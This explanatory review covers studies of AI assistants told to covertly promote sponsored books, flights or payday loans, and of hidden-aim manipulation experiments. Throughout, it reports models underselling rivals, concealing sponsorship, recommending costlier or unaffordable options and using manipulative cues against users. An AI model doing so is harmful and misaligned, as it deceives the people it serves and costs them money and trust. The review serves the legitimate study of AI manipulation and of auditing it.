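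The experiment took place in January and February 2026, with 2,012 American eBook readers and a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked with an assistant that showed them the five closest matches to each request. The assistant ran on one of five leading models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, although no publisher had paid.

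The search page and a neutral assistant both listed sponsored books first, and the neutral assistant used the catalogue's description of every book. A promoting assistant was told to push sponsored books strongly without revealing this. A labelled assistant pushed them just as strongly, but participants were warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. A discreet assistant was told to push sponsored books without arousing suspicion.

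| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book over $1 | Change in keeping after learning of the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral assistant | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Promoting assistant | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled assistant | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
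| Discreet assistant | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference compared with random choice, which would have led people to pick one 20% of the time. What the assistant wrote had a large effect. When it promoted the sponsored books, the share of people who picked one ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but the differences between models could have been due to chance.

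Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the sponsored books' popularity can't be explained by their suiting people better, as a real advertiser might claim of its product. Suppose each participant had one best match among the books on display. That book was sponsored for about 20 participants in 100. With the promoting assistant, 61 in 100 chose a sponsored book, so at least 41 in 100 must have chosen one when an unsponsored book would have suited them better. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 7 in 100 for the neutral assistant.

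These figures don't show how much anyone lost, because people often choose badly without help. Someone who would have picked one of the five books at random loses nothing on average when an assistant steers them to a random book. "Suited" also refers to the tastes participants had when they arrived. If the assistant changed those tastes, the sponsored book may have become the best match for their new ones.

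### Underselling the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues sorted the assistants' tactics into eleven kinds and used three language models to look for them in the conversations, after checking the models' judgments against those of two people. The promoting assistant praised nearly every sponsored book in glowing terms, though the praise was rarely demonstrably false. Compared with unsponsored books, it was 65 percentage points more likely to tie sponsored books to the participant's tastes and 43 points more likely to make impressive claims about them that nobody could check against the catalogue.

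The assistant also made unsponsored books look worse. It was 55 percentage points more likely to attach a caveat or warning to them than to sponsored books, and 42 points more likely to describe them flatly, with no reason to read them. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

This underselling predicted people's choices better than any kind of praise did. Participants were 21 points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the assistant attached caveats to every rival but not to that book than when it treated them all alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the participant's tastes. Glowing praise was so common that the researchers couldn't measure its effect. The other figures don't prove that the tactics changed people's choices, because the assistants chose their tactics during each conversation and may have tried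 harder with people who were already wavering.

The discreet assistant's results fit the same explanation. It rarely gave rivals flat descriptions, and its success rate was 20 percentage points lower. The differences in tactics account for a little over half of that gap.

So much of the steering probably worked through beliefs, as in selective disclosure. A participant who read two dull sentences about a novel still liked that sort of novel, but never learned why they might enjoy this one. Appeals to a participant's tastes are harder to classify. If someone loves slow family sagas, telling them that a book is one gives them useful information, but telling them that it is for people who feel things deeply is closer to the portrait of the coffee machine's owners.

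Only 22% of participants who talked with the promoting assistant reported any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. A combined score, which counts people who noticed nothing as zero, was 18% for the promoting assistant, 10% for the discreet one and 35% for the labelled one. User ratings would not have exposed the steering, because participants rated their experience with the neutral and promoting assistants almost identically, at about 4.2 out of 5. They rated the search page lower, at 3.8.

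### Would they rather have a dollar?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no clear difference between any two groups. Salvi and colleagues argue that people who had merely given in to the assistant would have taken the $1. They conclude that the assistants created "genuine conviction".

But the assistants had influenced which book people chose, and the question was whether that book was worth more than a dollar. Someone who never heard what was good about the other four books could still be quite sure that theirs was worth more than a dollar. If the assistants steered people mainly by playing down the other books, this measure would tend to miss it.

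The books may also have been close substitutes, since they were the five best matches to the participant's own request, drawn from lists of readers' favourites. Suppose the best one is worth $1.80 to a reader and the others $1.70, $1.60, $1.50 and $1.40. Steering the reader to one of the other four at random costs them 25 cents on average, yet they will always refuse the dollar. In that case, the keeping rates are equal only because the choice between the books hardly mattered.

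Changed tastes could produce the same result even if the books differed widely in value. Suppose the other four are worth $1.50, $1.20, 90 cents and 60 cents. The average loss from steering is now 75 cents, and a steered reader whose tastes haven't changed should take the dollar half the time. But if the assistant's praise makes any book it promotes worth $1.90 to the reader, they will keep it every time. On average, they are 75 cents worse off by their earlier tastes and 10 cents better off by their later ones. This reader has "genuine conviction", but that doesn't tell us whether the assistant helped them. If the praise had instead given them a false belief about the book, they would feel the same conviction until they started reading.

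The experiment may also have been too small to detect a loss of interest. The promoting assistant changed the choices of about 34 more people in 100 than the neutral one did. Judging by how often people kept their books with the neutral assistant, only about 10 of those 34 would have kept the book they would have chosen without steering. If steering had made half of those 10 lose interest, the share of people using the promoting assistant who kept their book would have fallen by only 5 points. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect differences of about 10 points in which books people chose.

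The results make a fall of that size fairly unlikely, though. The share of participants who kept their book was 7.4 points higher with the promoting assistant than with the neutral one, with an uncertainty range from 1.8 points lower to 16.5 points higher. The rates were similarly high with the labelled and discreet assistants. So promotion may have made people want their books somewhat more, even though the study found "no clear difference". That would give some support to Salvi and colleagues' reading, but an increase could equally come from new tastes, false beliefs or added enjoyment. Participants didn't report extra conviction, as their confidence that the book suited them averaged 3.8 out of 5 with both the promoting and neutral assistants.

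The stakes were also low. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book, and in a pilot nearly everyone took $2 instead, so few people can have lost more than $2 by ending up with the wrong book. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, and nobody was spending their own money. A user buying a $600 coffee machine has more reason to resist a sales pitch, but could also lose much more if it works.

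### After the truth came out

The researchers then told participants what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them choose between the book and the dollar again. In the groups whose assistants had promoted books, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues call this drop modest, since most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

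The drop looks larger if we leave out the people who had already taken the dollar. Of the about 152 participants who had kept a book after talking with the promoting assistant, 26 (17%) now gave it up, compared with 10 of about 133 (8%) who had used the search page. Some of the 152 had chosen unsponsored books and had little reason to reconsider. If people with sponsored books were as likely as everyone else to keep them at first, and only they changed their minds, more than a quarter of them did so. A few participants also switched from the dollar to the book.

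The change of mind is hard to interpret. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people were reacting against having been manipulated. An annoyed person may give up a book they would have enjoyed, and someone who dislikes admitting a mistake may keep one they wouldn't enjoy. The labelled assistant's results support the idea that annoyance mattered. Its participants had already received a warning and seen the labels, so the researchers told them little new about which books were sponsored, yet the share who kept their book fell by the same 5 points. Another explanation is that many of them never took in the labels.

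Participants also never heard what the assistant had left out about the other books. A better test would show them the same five books again, in random order and with the catalogue's descriptions, and let them swap for free. The neutral assistant's users would get the same offer, to show how often people swap for no particular reason. If the promoting assistant's users swapped much more often, that would show their original choices had depended on its wording.

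If they didn't, the books might be close substitutes, or the assistant might have changed the participants' tastes. To tell which, the researchers could ask similar readers who had not talked with any assistant how much they would pay to swap one book for another. If they would pay almost nothing, the books were close substitutes. If they would pay a lot, and the steered participants still turned down a better match after reading about it, the assistant had probably changed what those participants wanted. A developer could do the same with the two coffee machines by offering free exchanges after a month, when users would also know how the coffee tasted.

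Salvi and colleagues couldn't check whether people enjoyed their books. They had planned to send the books out, but for practical reasons paid participants the price instead. They discovered the problem only after collecting the data, so it can't have affected anyone's choices. The experiment also covered only one kind of product and a single conversation. Over months, users might come to trust an assistant more, or learn to recognize its sales talk. A real advertiser would also aim its promotion at the people most likely to want the product, which could make the promotion more effective and the purchases better matched to what buyers want.

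### What labels do

The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so this result doesn't show that labels don't work. But if the estimate is right, they removed only about a sixth of the 34 points that promotion had added. A regulator who objected only to hidden sponsorship would not object to the remaining effect, because the sponsorship was disclosed.

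Those remaining choices still weren't fully informed. The labelled assistant undersold rival books as much as the unlabelled one did, so participants knew which books were being promoted but didn't get a fair account of the others. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it to the assistant's arguments. Some models also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which was false in this experiment, though Nelson's theory of advertising makes the claim somewhat plausible when a seller has paid for the sponsorship.

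Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, found the more basic problem that people often overlook labels. At the University of Michigan, they built a chatbot that ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and wove products into its answers, and had 179 people use it for about half an hour. One group saw no advertising, another saw unlabelled advertising, and a third had a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained an advertisement. Roughly half of the third group said they had not noticed the link, and hardly anyone clicked on it.

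Most people who saw the advertising noticed that the chatbot mentioned brands, but fewer recognized this as advertising. One said it felt like the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than answers without advertising. When the advertising was labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Several tried to turn the advertising off by asking the chatbot to stop, which suggests that a disclosure inside the conversation might work better than a link beside it.

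The experiment had only about 30 people for each combination of model and advertising, so it can show little about small differences. The advertising was also unusually heavy, averaging nearly eight product mentions per conversation. Tang and colleagues measured people's opinions of the chatbot, not what they bought or wanted, so the results don't show whether the advertising influenced anyone's choices. The results do help explain why so many of Salvi and colleagues' participants reported no bias even when they could see the labels.

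### Assistants with two loyalties

The promoting assistants had forceful instructions, but a company might give much milder ones. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The models were told to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but the instructions left room for judgment. Each model had to recommend either a sponsoring airline's flight or a non-sponsored one at little more than half the price.

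Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, so a developer who tested an assistant with only one kind of customer could badly misjudge it. In a further test where the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

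The flights are a simpler case than the books. If they differ only in price and sponsorship, a customer who takes the expensive one is worse off whatever their tastes, as with the two bottles of bleach. But the experiment had no real customers. Some real customers would have noticed the price and looked elsewhere, and we can't estimate how many from Salvi and colleagues' participants, because they weren't paying.

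Wu and colleagues also had customers ask for a particular flight on an airline that wasn't a sponsor. All the models brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models mentioned the alternative, they left out its price in 21% of cases on average and didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65%.

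Pushing a product and hiding its sponsor didn't always go together. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably about 95% of the time, but disclosed the sponsorship more often than not. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never favoured the sponsored flight in its descriptions, but nearly always left out the sponsorship. Ranking these two models by missing disclosures alone would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by biased descriptions.

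The most worrying result concerned advice to customers in serious financial trouble. The researchers told ten models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, only when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, which shows that this instruction doesn't always lead a model to recommend loans that wouldn't help.

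### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, which it optimizes for what is most helpful to the user, and that it labels ads clearly. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

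ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly since its launch in February 2026. By the end of August it was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and that it now covered 89 countries, though The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83. A picture in GadgetBond's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in 31 European markets* (2026) shows ChatGPT giving advice on choosing a coffee machine, followed by a labelled advertisement for an espresso machine.

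A language model helps choose these advertisements. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that the model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation and that the selection process includes an auction. OpenAI says in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it also checks whether a conversation is suitable for advertising, to keep advertisements away from emotionally vulnerable people and out of other sensitive discussions.

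Other companies have combined advertising with AI. Tang and colleagues reported in 2024 that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe used people's chat histories to personalize advertisements. Salvi and colleagues name Google and Meta among the companies experimenting with sponsored content. Google puts advertisements in its AI search summaries.

OpenAI says that advertisements help people discover options they might not otherwise have found, which is the informative view of advertising. In the same statement, it cites a measurement firm that found a clear increase in sales for a wellness brand, with 67% of the additional purchases coming from new customers. This is some evidence for OpenAI's claim because, by the reasoning in Ackerberg's yogurt study, information should mainly affect people who haven't tried a product. But an attractive image can also win new customers, and the firm works with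 OpenAI on measuring advertising.

OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a visual ad format that may work more like the portrait of the coffee machine's owners. OpenAI says the pictures can show the experiences a product makes possible and help people imagine how it could fit into their lives.

### Is it enough to keep sponsors out of the answer?

The book experiment gives a good reason to separate advertising from answers. The assistant's arguments helped sponsored books a great deal, while listing them first made little difference. If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT's users will avoid the kind of influence that had by far the largest effect. Salvi and colleagues likewise suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals. They also suggest independent audits of assistants' instructions and behaviour.

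Users can't easily check whether a company is keeping such a promise, since most participants noticed nothing and were just as satisfied with the promoting assistant. Outsiders could ask an assistant the same questions before and after a firm starts to advertise, and count how often the firm's products appear in the answers. But firms often start advertising when they have something new to sell, and the new product might deserve the extra mentions. OpenAI could avoid this problem by randomly assigning some conversations to a version of ChatGPT with no connection to the advertising system, and letting an auditor compare the answers.

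Separation also depends on users seeing where the answer ends. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes the advertisements as visually separate, but *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the launch, argues that a grey background and the word "Sponsored" barely distinguish them from the answer. It compares this with how Google's advertising labels became less conspicuous over the years. Placement matters too. If an answer explains why a steel body lasts longer, an advertisement for a steel machine directly below would benefit from that explanation, even if no payment had influenced the answer.

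The commentary also points out that OpenAI now has something else to optimize for. A company can be impartial between advertisers and still earn more when people talk about shopping. Suppose a user complains about rushed mornings. One assistant suggests getting up earlier, and another suggests looking at coffee machines. The second answer favours no particular seller, but it creates a place for an advertisement. None of these sources shows that ChatGPT steers conversations towards products. To find out, an auditor would have to track how often conversations turn to products, as well as which products the assistant recommends.

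Unusually, OpenAI lets people on the free tier turn off advertisements if they accept fewer free messages a day. This is close to a real version of the test that Becker and Murphy's theory suggests, because someone who gives up messages to avoid advertisements is treating the advertisements as a "bad". The share of users who accept the trade would be useful evidence, though many people never change their settings, and those who keep the advertisements may just want the messages.

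Keeping sponsors out doesn't prevent persuasion that nobody paid for, and OpenAI's promises cover only its own assistant. A travel company can build a booking assistant on the same kind of model and tell it to favour the airlines that pay commission, so Wu and colleagues argue that each company should have to show that its chatbot puts users first. Telling a model to put users first may not be enough. When the researchers instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the expensive flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often than without the instruction, in many cases over 90% of the time.

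## Can manipulation be recognised by the way it works?

The book experiment looked for steering in what people chose and whether they stuck with it. Most AI researchers who study manipulation look instead at how the influence worked, asking whether an assistant gave the user reasons and evidence or bypassed the user's reasoning. If this approach works, a developer can assess a conversation without deciding whose tastes to judge it by or waiting to see what the user does next.

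### Reasons and ways round them

Much of this work uses definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mainly at Google DeepMind. It defines "persuasion" as any resistible influence on what someone believes or does, and divides it into two kinds. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's "cognitive autonomy" or the quality of their decision-making.

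Both definitions cover changes in behaviour, beliefs and preferences, so neither follows the economists' distinction. Neither requires an intention to manipulate, although many philosophers think manipulation does. Leaving intention out makes the definitions easier to apply to AI, because it is hard to say what a model intends.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate the harm done by a process from the harm done by its outcome. An assistant that persuades people to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, so developers often can't predict whether an outcome will be harmful. On many accounts, manipulation does some harm to a person's autonomy whatever the outcome, though other considerations can outweigh this harm. Rational persuasion doesn't do this harm, but it can still lead to a harmful outcome. For example, someone may have excellent reasons to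 cook a child a nutritious meal and not know that the child is allergic to it.

The two kinds often occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their list of manipulative mechanisms includes cherry-picking, so the list of the $600 coffee machine's merits might count as manipulation even though every item on it is true.

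### Counting manipulative cues

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment based on these definitions, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The 10,101 participants were from Britain, the United States and India. Each considered a public policy, a way of dividing money between a steady fund and a risky one, or a choice between two food supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more.

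About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their payment on an investment. They didn't know that the funds and supplements were fictitious.

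The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or treating them as outsiders
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers used a language model to find these cues, but only in the policy conversations, where they had checked its accuracy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

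| Topic | Gemini compared with the cards | Instructions to manipulate compared with the goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more people's views and led more people to sign a petition | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more people's views and led more people to stake money | Strengthened more people's existing views, but no clear difference in how many switched sides or staked money |
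| Health | With the goal alone, Gemini strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did | Led more people to switch sides |

The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success. In the policy conversations, the model produced more than three times as many responses with cues when told to use them, but it was no more effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while disparaging others and raising doubts about the person's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations are hard to interpret because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

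This doesn't refute the process approach, since its supporters think manipulation is wrong even when it fails. But a developer can't use the number of cues to estimate how many people an assistant will influence. The count also misses selective disclosure. Gemini argued for one side in every conversation, but cherry-picking was not among the eight cues, so an entirely one-sided conversation could count as free of manipulation.

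The results can't be sorted by the economists' distinction between beliefs and tastes either. A participant who moved money into the risky fund may have come to expect higher returns, which is a change in belief, or to mind losses less, which is a change in taste. Stated views were also an imperfect guide to behaviour. On health and public policy, participants in India were more likely than others to act on their views, although their existing views strengthened less often.

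Evidence can be persuasive without any of the eight cues. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, reports that people who were not persuaded often complained of shallow answers or too little evidence, though some also distrusted the AI.

### Hidden aims

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) varied what the assistant was trying to achieve. Their framework, PUPPET, classifies influence as manipulative based on how hidden it is, whether it exploits weaknesses and whether it targets an individual. Whether the influence is wrong is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on whether it benefits the user. Manipulation can therefore be benign in PUPPET, while Akbulut and colleagues treat it as harmful by definition.

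In the experiment, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some talked with an assistant that had no hidden aim. Others talked with one that had a harmful hidden aim, such as getting them to spend more, or a prosocial one, such as pointing them towards cheaper alternatives. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

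| Assistant's hidden aim | Average shift towards the aim, without personal information | Average shift, with personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Prosocial | −2.8 points | −0.4 points |

The prosocial shifts were not clearly different from zero, and giving the assistant personal information made no clear difference. Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. They also offer a more ordinary explanation, that people may already have agreed with the prosocial position. Suppose a user's agreement that risky investments are generally beneficial starts at 15 out of 100. A harmful assistant can raise it by up to 85 points, while a prosocial one can lower it by only 15. The experiment therefore doesn't show that harmful advice is inherently more convincing.

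The researchers then gave four language models the conversations and people's initial ratings, and asked them to predict the final ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so even the best predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people. The average error was at least 14 points, more than the average effect of a harmful aim. The average shift was 3.3 points. GPT-4o predicted 2.0, while Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted 5.5 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1, so Shen and colleagues' statement that models underestimate the shifts is true of only some of them.

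Existing tools for detecting manipulative language did worse. Shen and colleagues tried nine measures from earlier research, and eight had no clear relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. These tools may still be good at finding manipulative language, even though they are poor at predicting its effect.

A smaller experiment suggests that an assistant with a hidden aim can steer people without any special technique. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical problems with an assistant. For emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with a neutral assistant and 42.3% with one that had a hidden aim. The rate was almost the same, 41.5%, when the assistant with a hidden aim was also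 given a set of psychological tactics. In financial decisions, both manipulative assistants caused harmful switches in about 60% of cases, but 28.9% of users volunteered suspicions about the one with tactics and 13.2% about the one without. A developer who removed only the recognizable tactics might therefore make an assistant's steering harder to notice without making it less effective.

### What users notice

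*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, September 2026) reports an experiment on personalized advice. The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank the shares of three drug companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The researchers chose the ranking the assistant would defend in advance, without regard to the participant. For half of the participants, the assistant tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income and values.

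Of the people who received these personalized arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. As in the book experiment, the effect didn't show up in users' ratings of the assistant, which were similar in both groups for correctness, trustworthiness and intelligence. Those who received personalized arguments did report feeling more influenced (5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5), but this didn't stop them from changing their rankings.

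People can also be wrong about which assistant moved them. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 British participants discuss a controversial topic with a model that argued for one side. Participants found the model more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved further when it disagreed with them. Part of this gap may be statistical, because people who give a strong answer once often give a milder one the next time, which here would look like movement towards a model that disagreed. The experiment had no comparison group without a conversation, so it could not measure the size of this effect. Still, the result gives developers a good reason not to use ratings of persuasiveness in place of measured changes in opinion.

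It is hard to say whether the personalized advice about shares was manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues think personalization does little harm in itself, and that tailoring good reasons to the listener can be part of a proper explanation. A 30-year-old saving for retirement has more reason than a 64-year-old to consider a company that may take decades to grow. But the assistant had to defend whichever of the six possible rankings it received. A developer could give it the opposite ranking and see whether it used the user's age to support that one too. If it did, the user's age wasn't really a reason for either ranking, however sensible each argument sounded.

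Personal context doesn't always make an assistant more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and Verberne (2026) studied an assistant that argued against experts' recommendations, and found that a neutral version without personal context was the most persuasive. Adding either context or warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive.

Telling users about manipulation as it happens looks more promising than relying on them to notice it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that highlighted manipulative wording, explained it and named the incentive it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the assistant's aim. The labels in the book experiment, which didn't explain the assistant's tactics, had a much weaker effect. But every assistant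 in Smith and colleagues' experiment was manipulative, so the result doesn't show whether mistaken warnings would lead people to reject good advice.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants Claude to behave, draws a similar line to El-Sayed and colleagues. It treats non-manipulation as part of honesty, as thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Claude may try to change someone's mind with evidence and well-reasoned arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's reasoning. Anthropic considers it a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable disclosing. Businesses that build products on Claude may not direct it to manipulate users against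 the users' interests. Claude may still write a one-sided essay if a user asks for one.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbid a model to steer users to pursue its own agenda. They count psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasizing some viewpoints as steering. A model may write general political persuasion on request, but not messages designed to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

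Under either document, whether influence is acceptable depends on how the model exerts it, so a model may change a user's tastes if it does so by acceptable means. The documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always comply. In the book experiment, models from both companies covertly promoted sponsored books when the researchers told them to.

### When a feeling is a good reason

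Suppose the maker of the $250 coffee machine recalls it because it can catch fire. A user knows this but keeps leaving it on overnight, and the assistant asks them to imagine a fire starting while their children are asleep. Software that counts appeals to fear might flag this. But the danger is real, and fear may help the user take it as seriously as they should. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotions can belong in sound reasoning. The same words would be manipulative if the machine were safe, so classifying them requires knowing whether the machine is safe.

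An emotional appeal also has to be relevant to the choice. The user who read the portrait of the $600 machine's owners really was tired of rushed mornings. But if the $250 machine is just as quick and makes the same coffee, the portrait fits its owners equally well, so it gives the user no reason to pay $350 more unless they enjoy the image itself. A developer could test an appeal's relevance by swapping the machines' names and asking people who know both machines whether the portrait is any less accurate.

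Similarly, a calm tone doesn't rule out manipulation. An assistant could recommend the $600 machine in three paragraphs about pump pressure and boiler design that the user can't follow. El-Sayed and colleagues regard arguments the listener can't understand as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The same paragraphs might be good advice for someone who repairs coffee machines.

### Where the two lines disagree

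An assistant can change either beliefs or tastes by either kind of process.

| | Changes beliefs | Changes tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Gives reasons or evidence | Compares the prices of two machines that make the same coffee | Argues that coffee growers deserve as much concern as baristas |
| Gets round reasoning | Falsely says that most owners have returned a recalled machine | Shames a user until they want a more impressive kitchen |

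Economists would call the influence in the left-hand column informative and that in the right-hand column persuasive. El-Sayed and colleagues would call the upper row rational persuasion and the lower row manipulation. The two approaches conflict in the upper-right and lower-left cells.

In the argument about growers, a user who pays $10 for a bag of beans already knows that growers receive very little of it. The assistant points out that the user tips baristas generously, and asks why the people who grow the coffee should matter less. The user thinks it over, finds no good answer and starts buying $14 beans that pay growers more. The assistant supplied no new facts about the coffee and used no trick. El-Sayed and colleagues would probably approve of the process, but an economist would see a change in tastes. The extra $4 is wasted if judged by the user's earlier tastes but well spent if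 judged by their later ones. The process approach can't settle which tastes to use, because a good argument can still lead someone to value things they didn't value before. An economist who holds tastes fixed might reply that the user had always cared about fairness and had only now worked out what it required.

In the other case, a user has read the recall notice for their coffee machine and doesn't believe it. The assistant explains the evidence and, when that fails to convince the user, falsely says that most other owners have already returned theirs. The user then accepts that the machine is dangerous and sends it back. They never wanted a fire, so their tastes haven't changed, and they are better off by both their earlier and later tastes. An economist would therefore classify this as informative influence, and a calculation of consumer surplus would show a gain. El-Sayed and colleagues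 would call it manipulation, because the assistant misrepresented what other people had done and used pressure to conform after the evidence had failed to persuade the user. They could still conclude that preventing a fire outweighed the wrong.

A surplus calculation that counted only the returned machine would leave out the damage to the user's trust. If the user later learned that the assistant had lied about the other owners, they would have less reason to believe its next safety warning, even if that warning was true.

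## Would the person endorse the change in what they value?

An assistant can change what a user values without lying, as in the argument about coffee growers. Suppose Helen, an architect, sees her friends three evenings a week. Every night she asks an assistant to help her plan the next day. It asks detailed questions about her projects but gives short, polite replies about her friends. When she has too much to do, it suggests postponing dinner with friends rather than a deadline. A year later she works most evenings, sees her friends once a month and is happy with that. She knew all along what a promotion would involve and what her friends were like, so her beliefs have hardly changed. But she now cares more about her career and less about her friends.

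Tom's assistant did the reverse. He wanted above all to become a partner in his law firm, but the assistant asked about his friends and said little about his cases. After a year he has turned down a partnership and goes out three evenings a week. Many people would say Tom's assistant helped him and Helen's harmed her. But both assistants used the same method, so that judgment must rest on something else, such as a belief that friendship matters more than success. A developer who doesn't want to rank other people's lives could apply the endorsement test by checking whether Helen and Tom, properly informed, approve of how their tastes changed.

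### Wants that come from someone else

In an older argument, Galbraith (1958) judged wants by their source. He wrote in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, that a want can't be urgent if somebody has to contrive it. He imagined a man whom demons torment each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. If the demons come uninvited, it makes sense to supply the goods. But if the man bred the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirs them up, he might be better off with fewer demons.

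Galbraith accepted that wants can have frivolous or even immoral origins and still be worth satisfying. He objected when the process that satisfies a want also creates it, through advertising or by making people envy what their neighbours buy. In that case a country can produce more without making anyone better off, because people's wants grow along with output.

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied that nearly all wants come from other people. We are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and schools employ writers to give pupils a taste for literature. Hayek argued that if a want is unimportant because somebody created it, then our wants for literature, music and painting are unimportant too.

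This is a good reply to anyone who would dismiss Helen's ambition merely because an assistant encouraged it. But Galbraith is still right that a company that creates a want and then satisfies it can't use its sales to prove that it has made people better off. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create. If Helen now spends two hours a night working with the assistant, that is poor evidence that it has improved her life.

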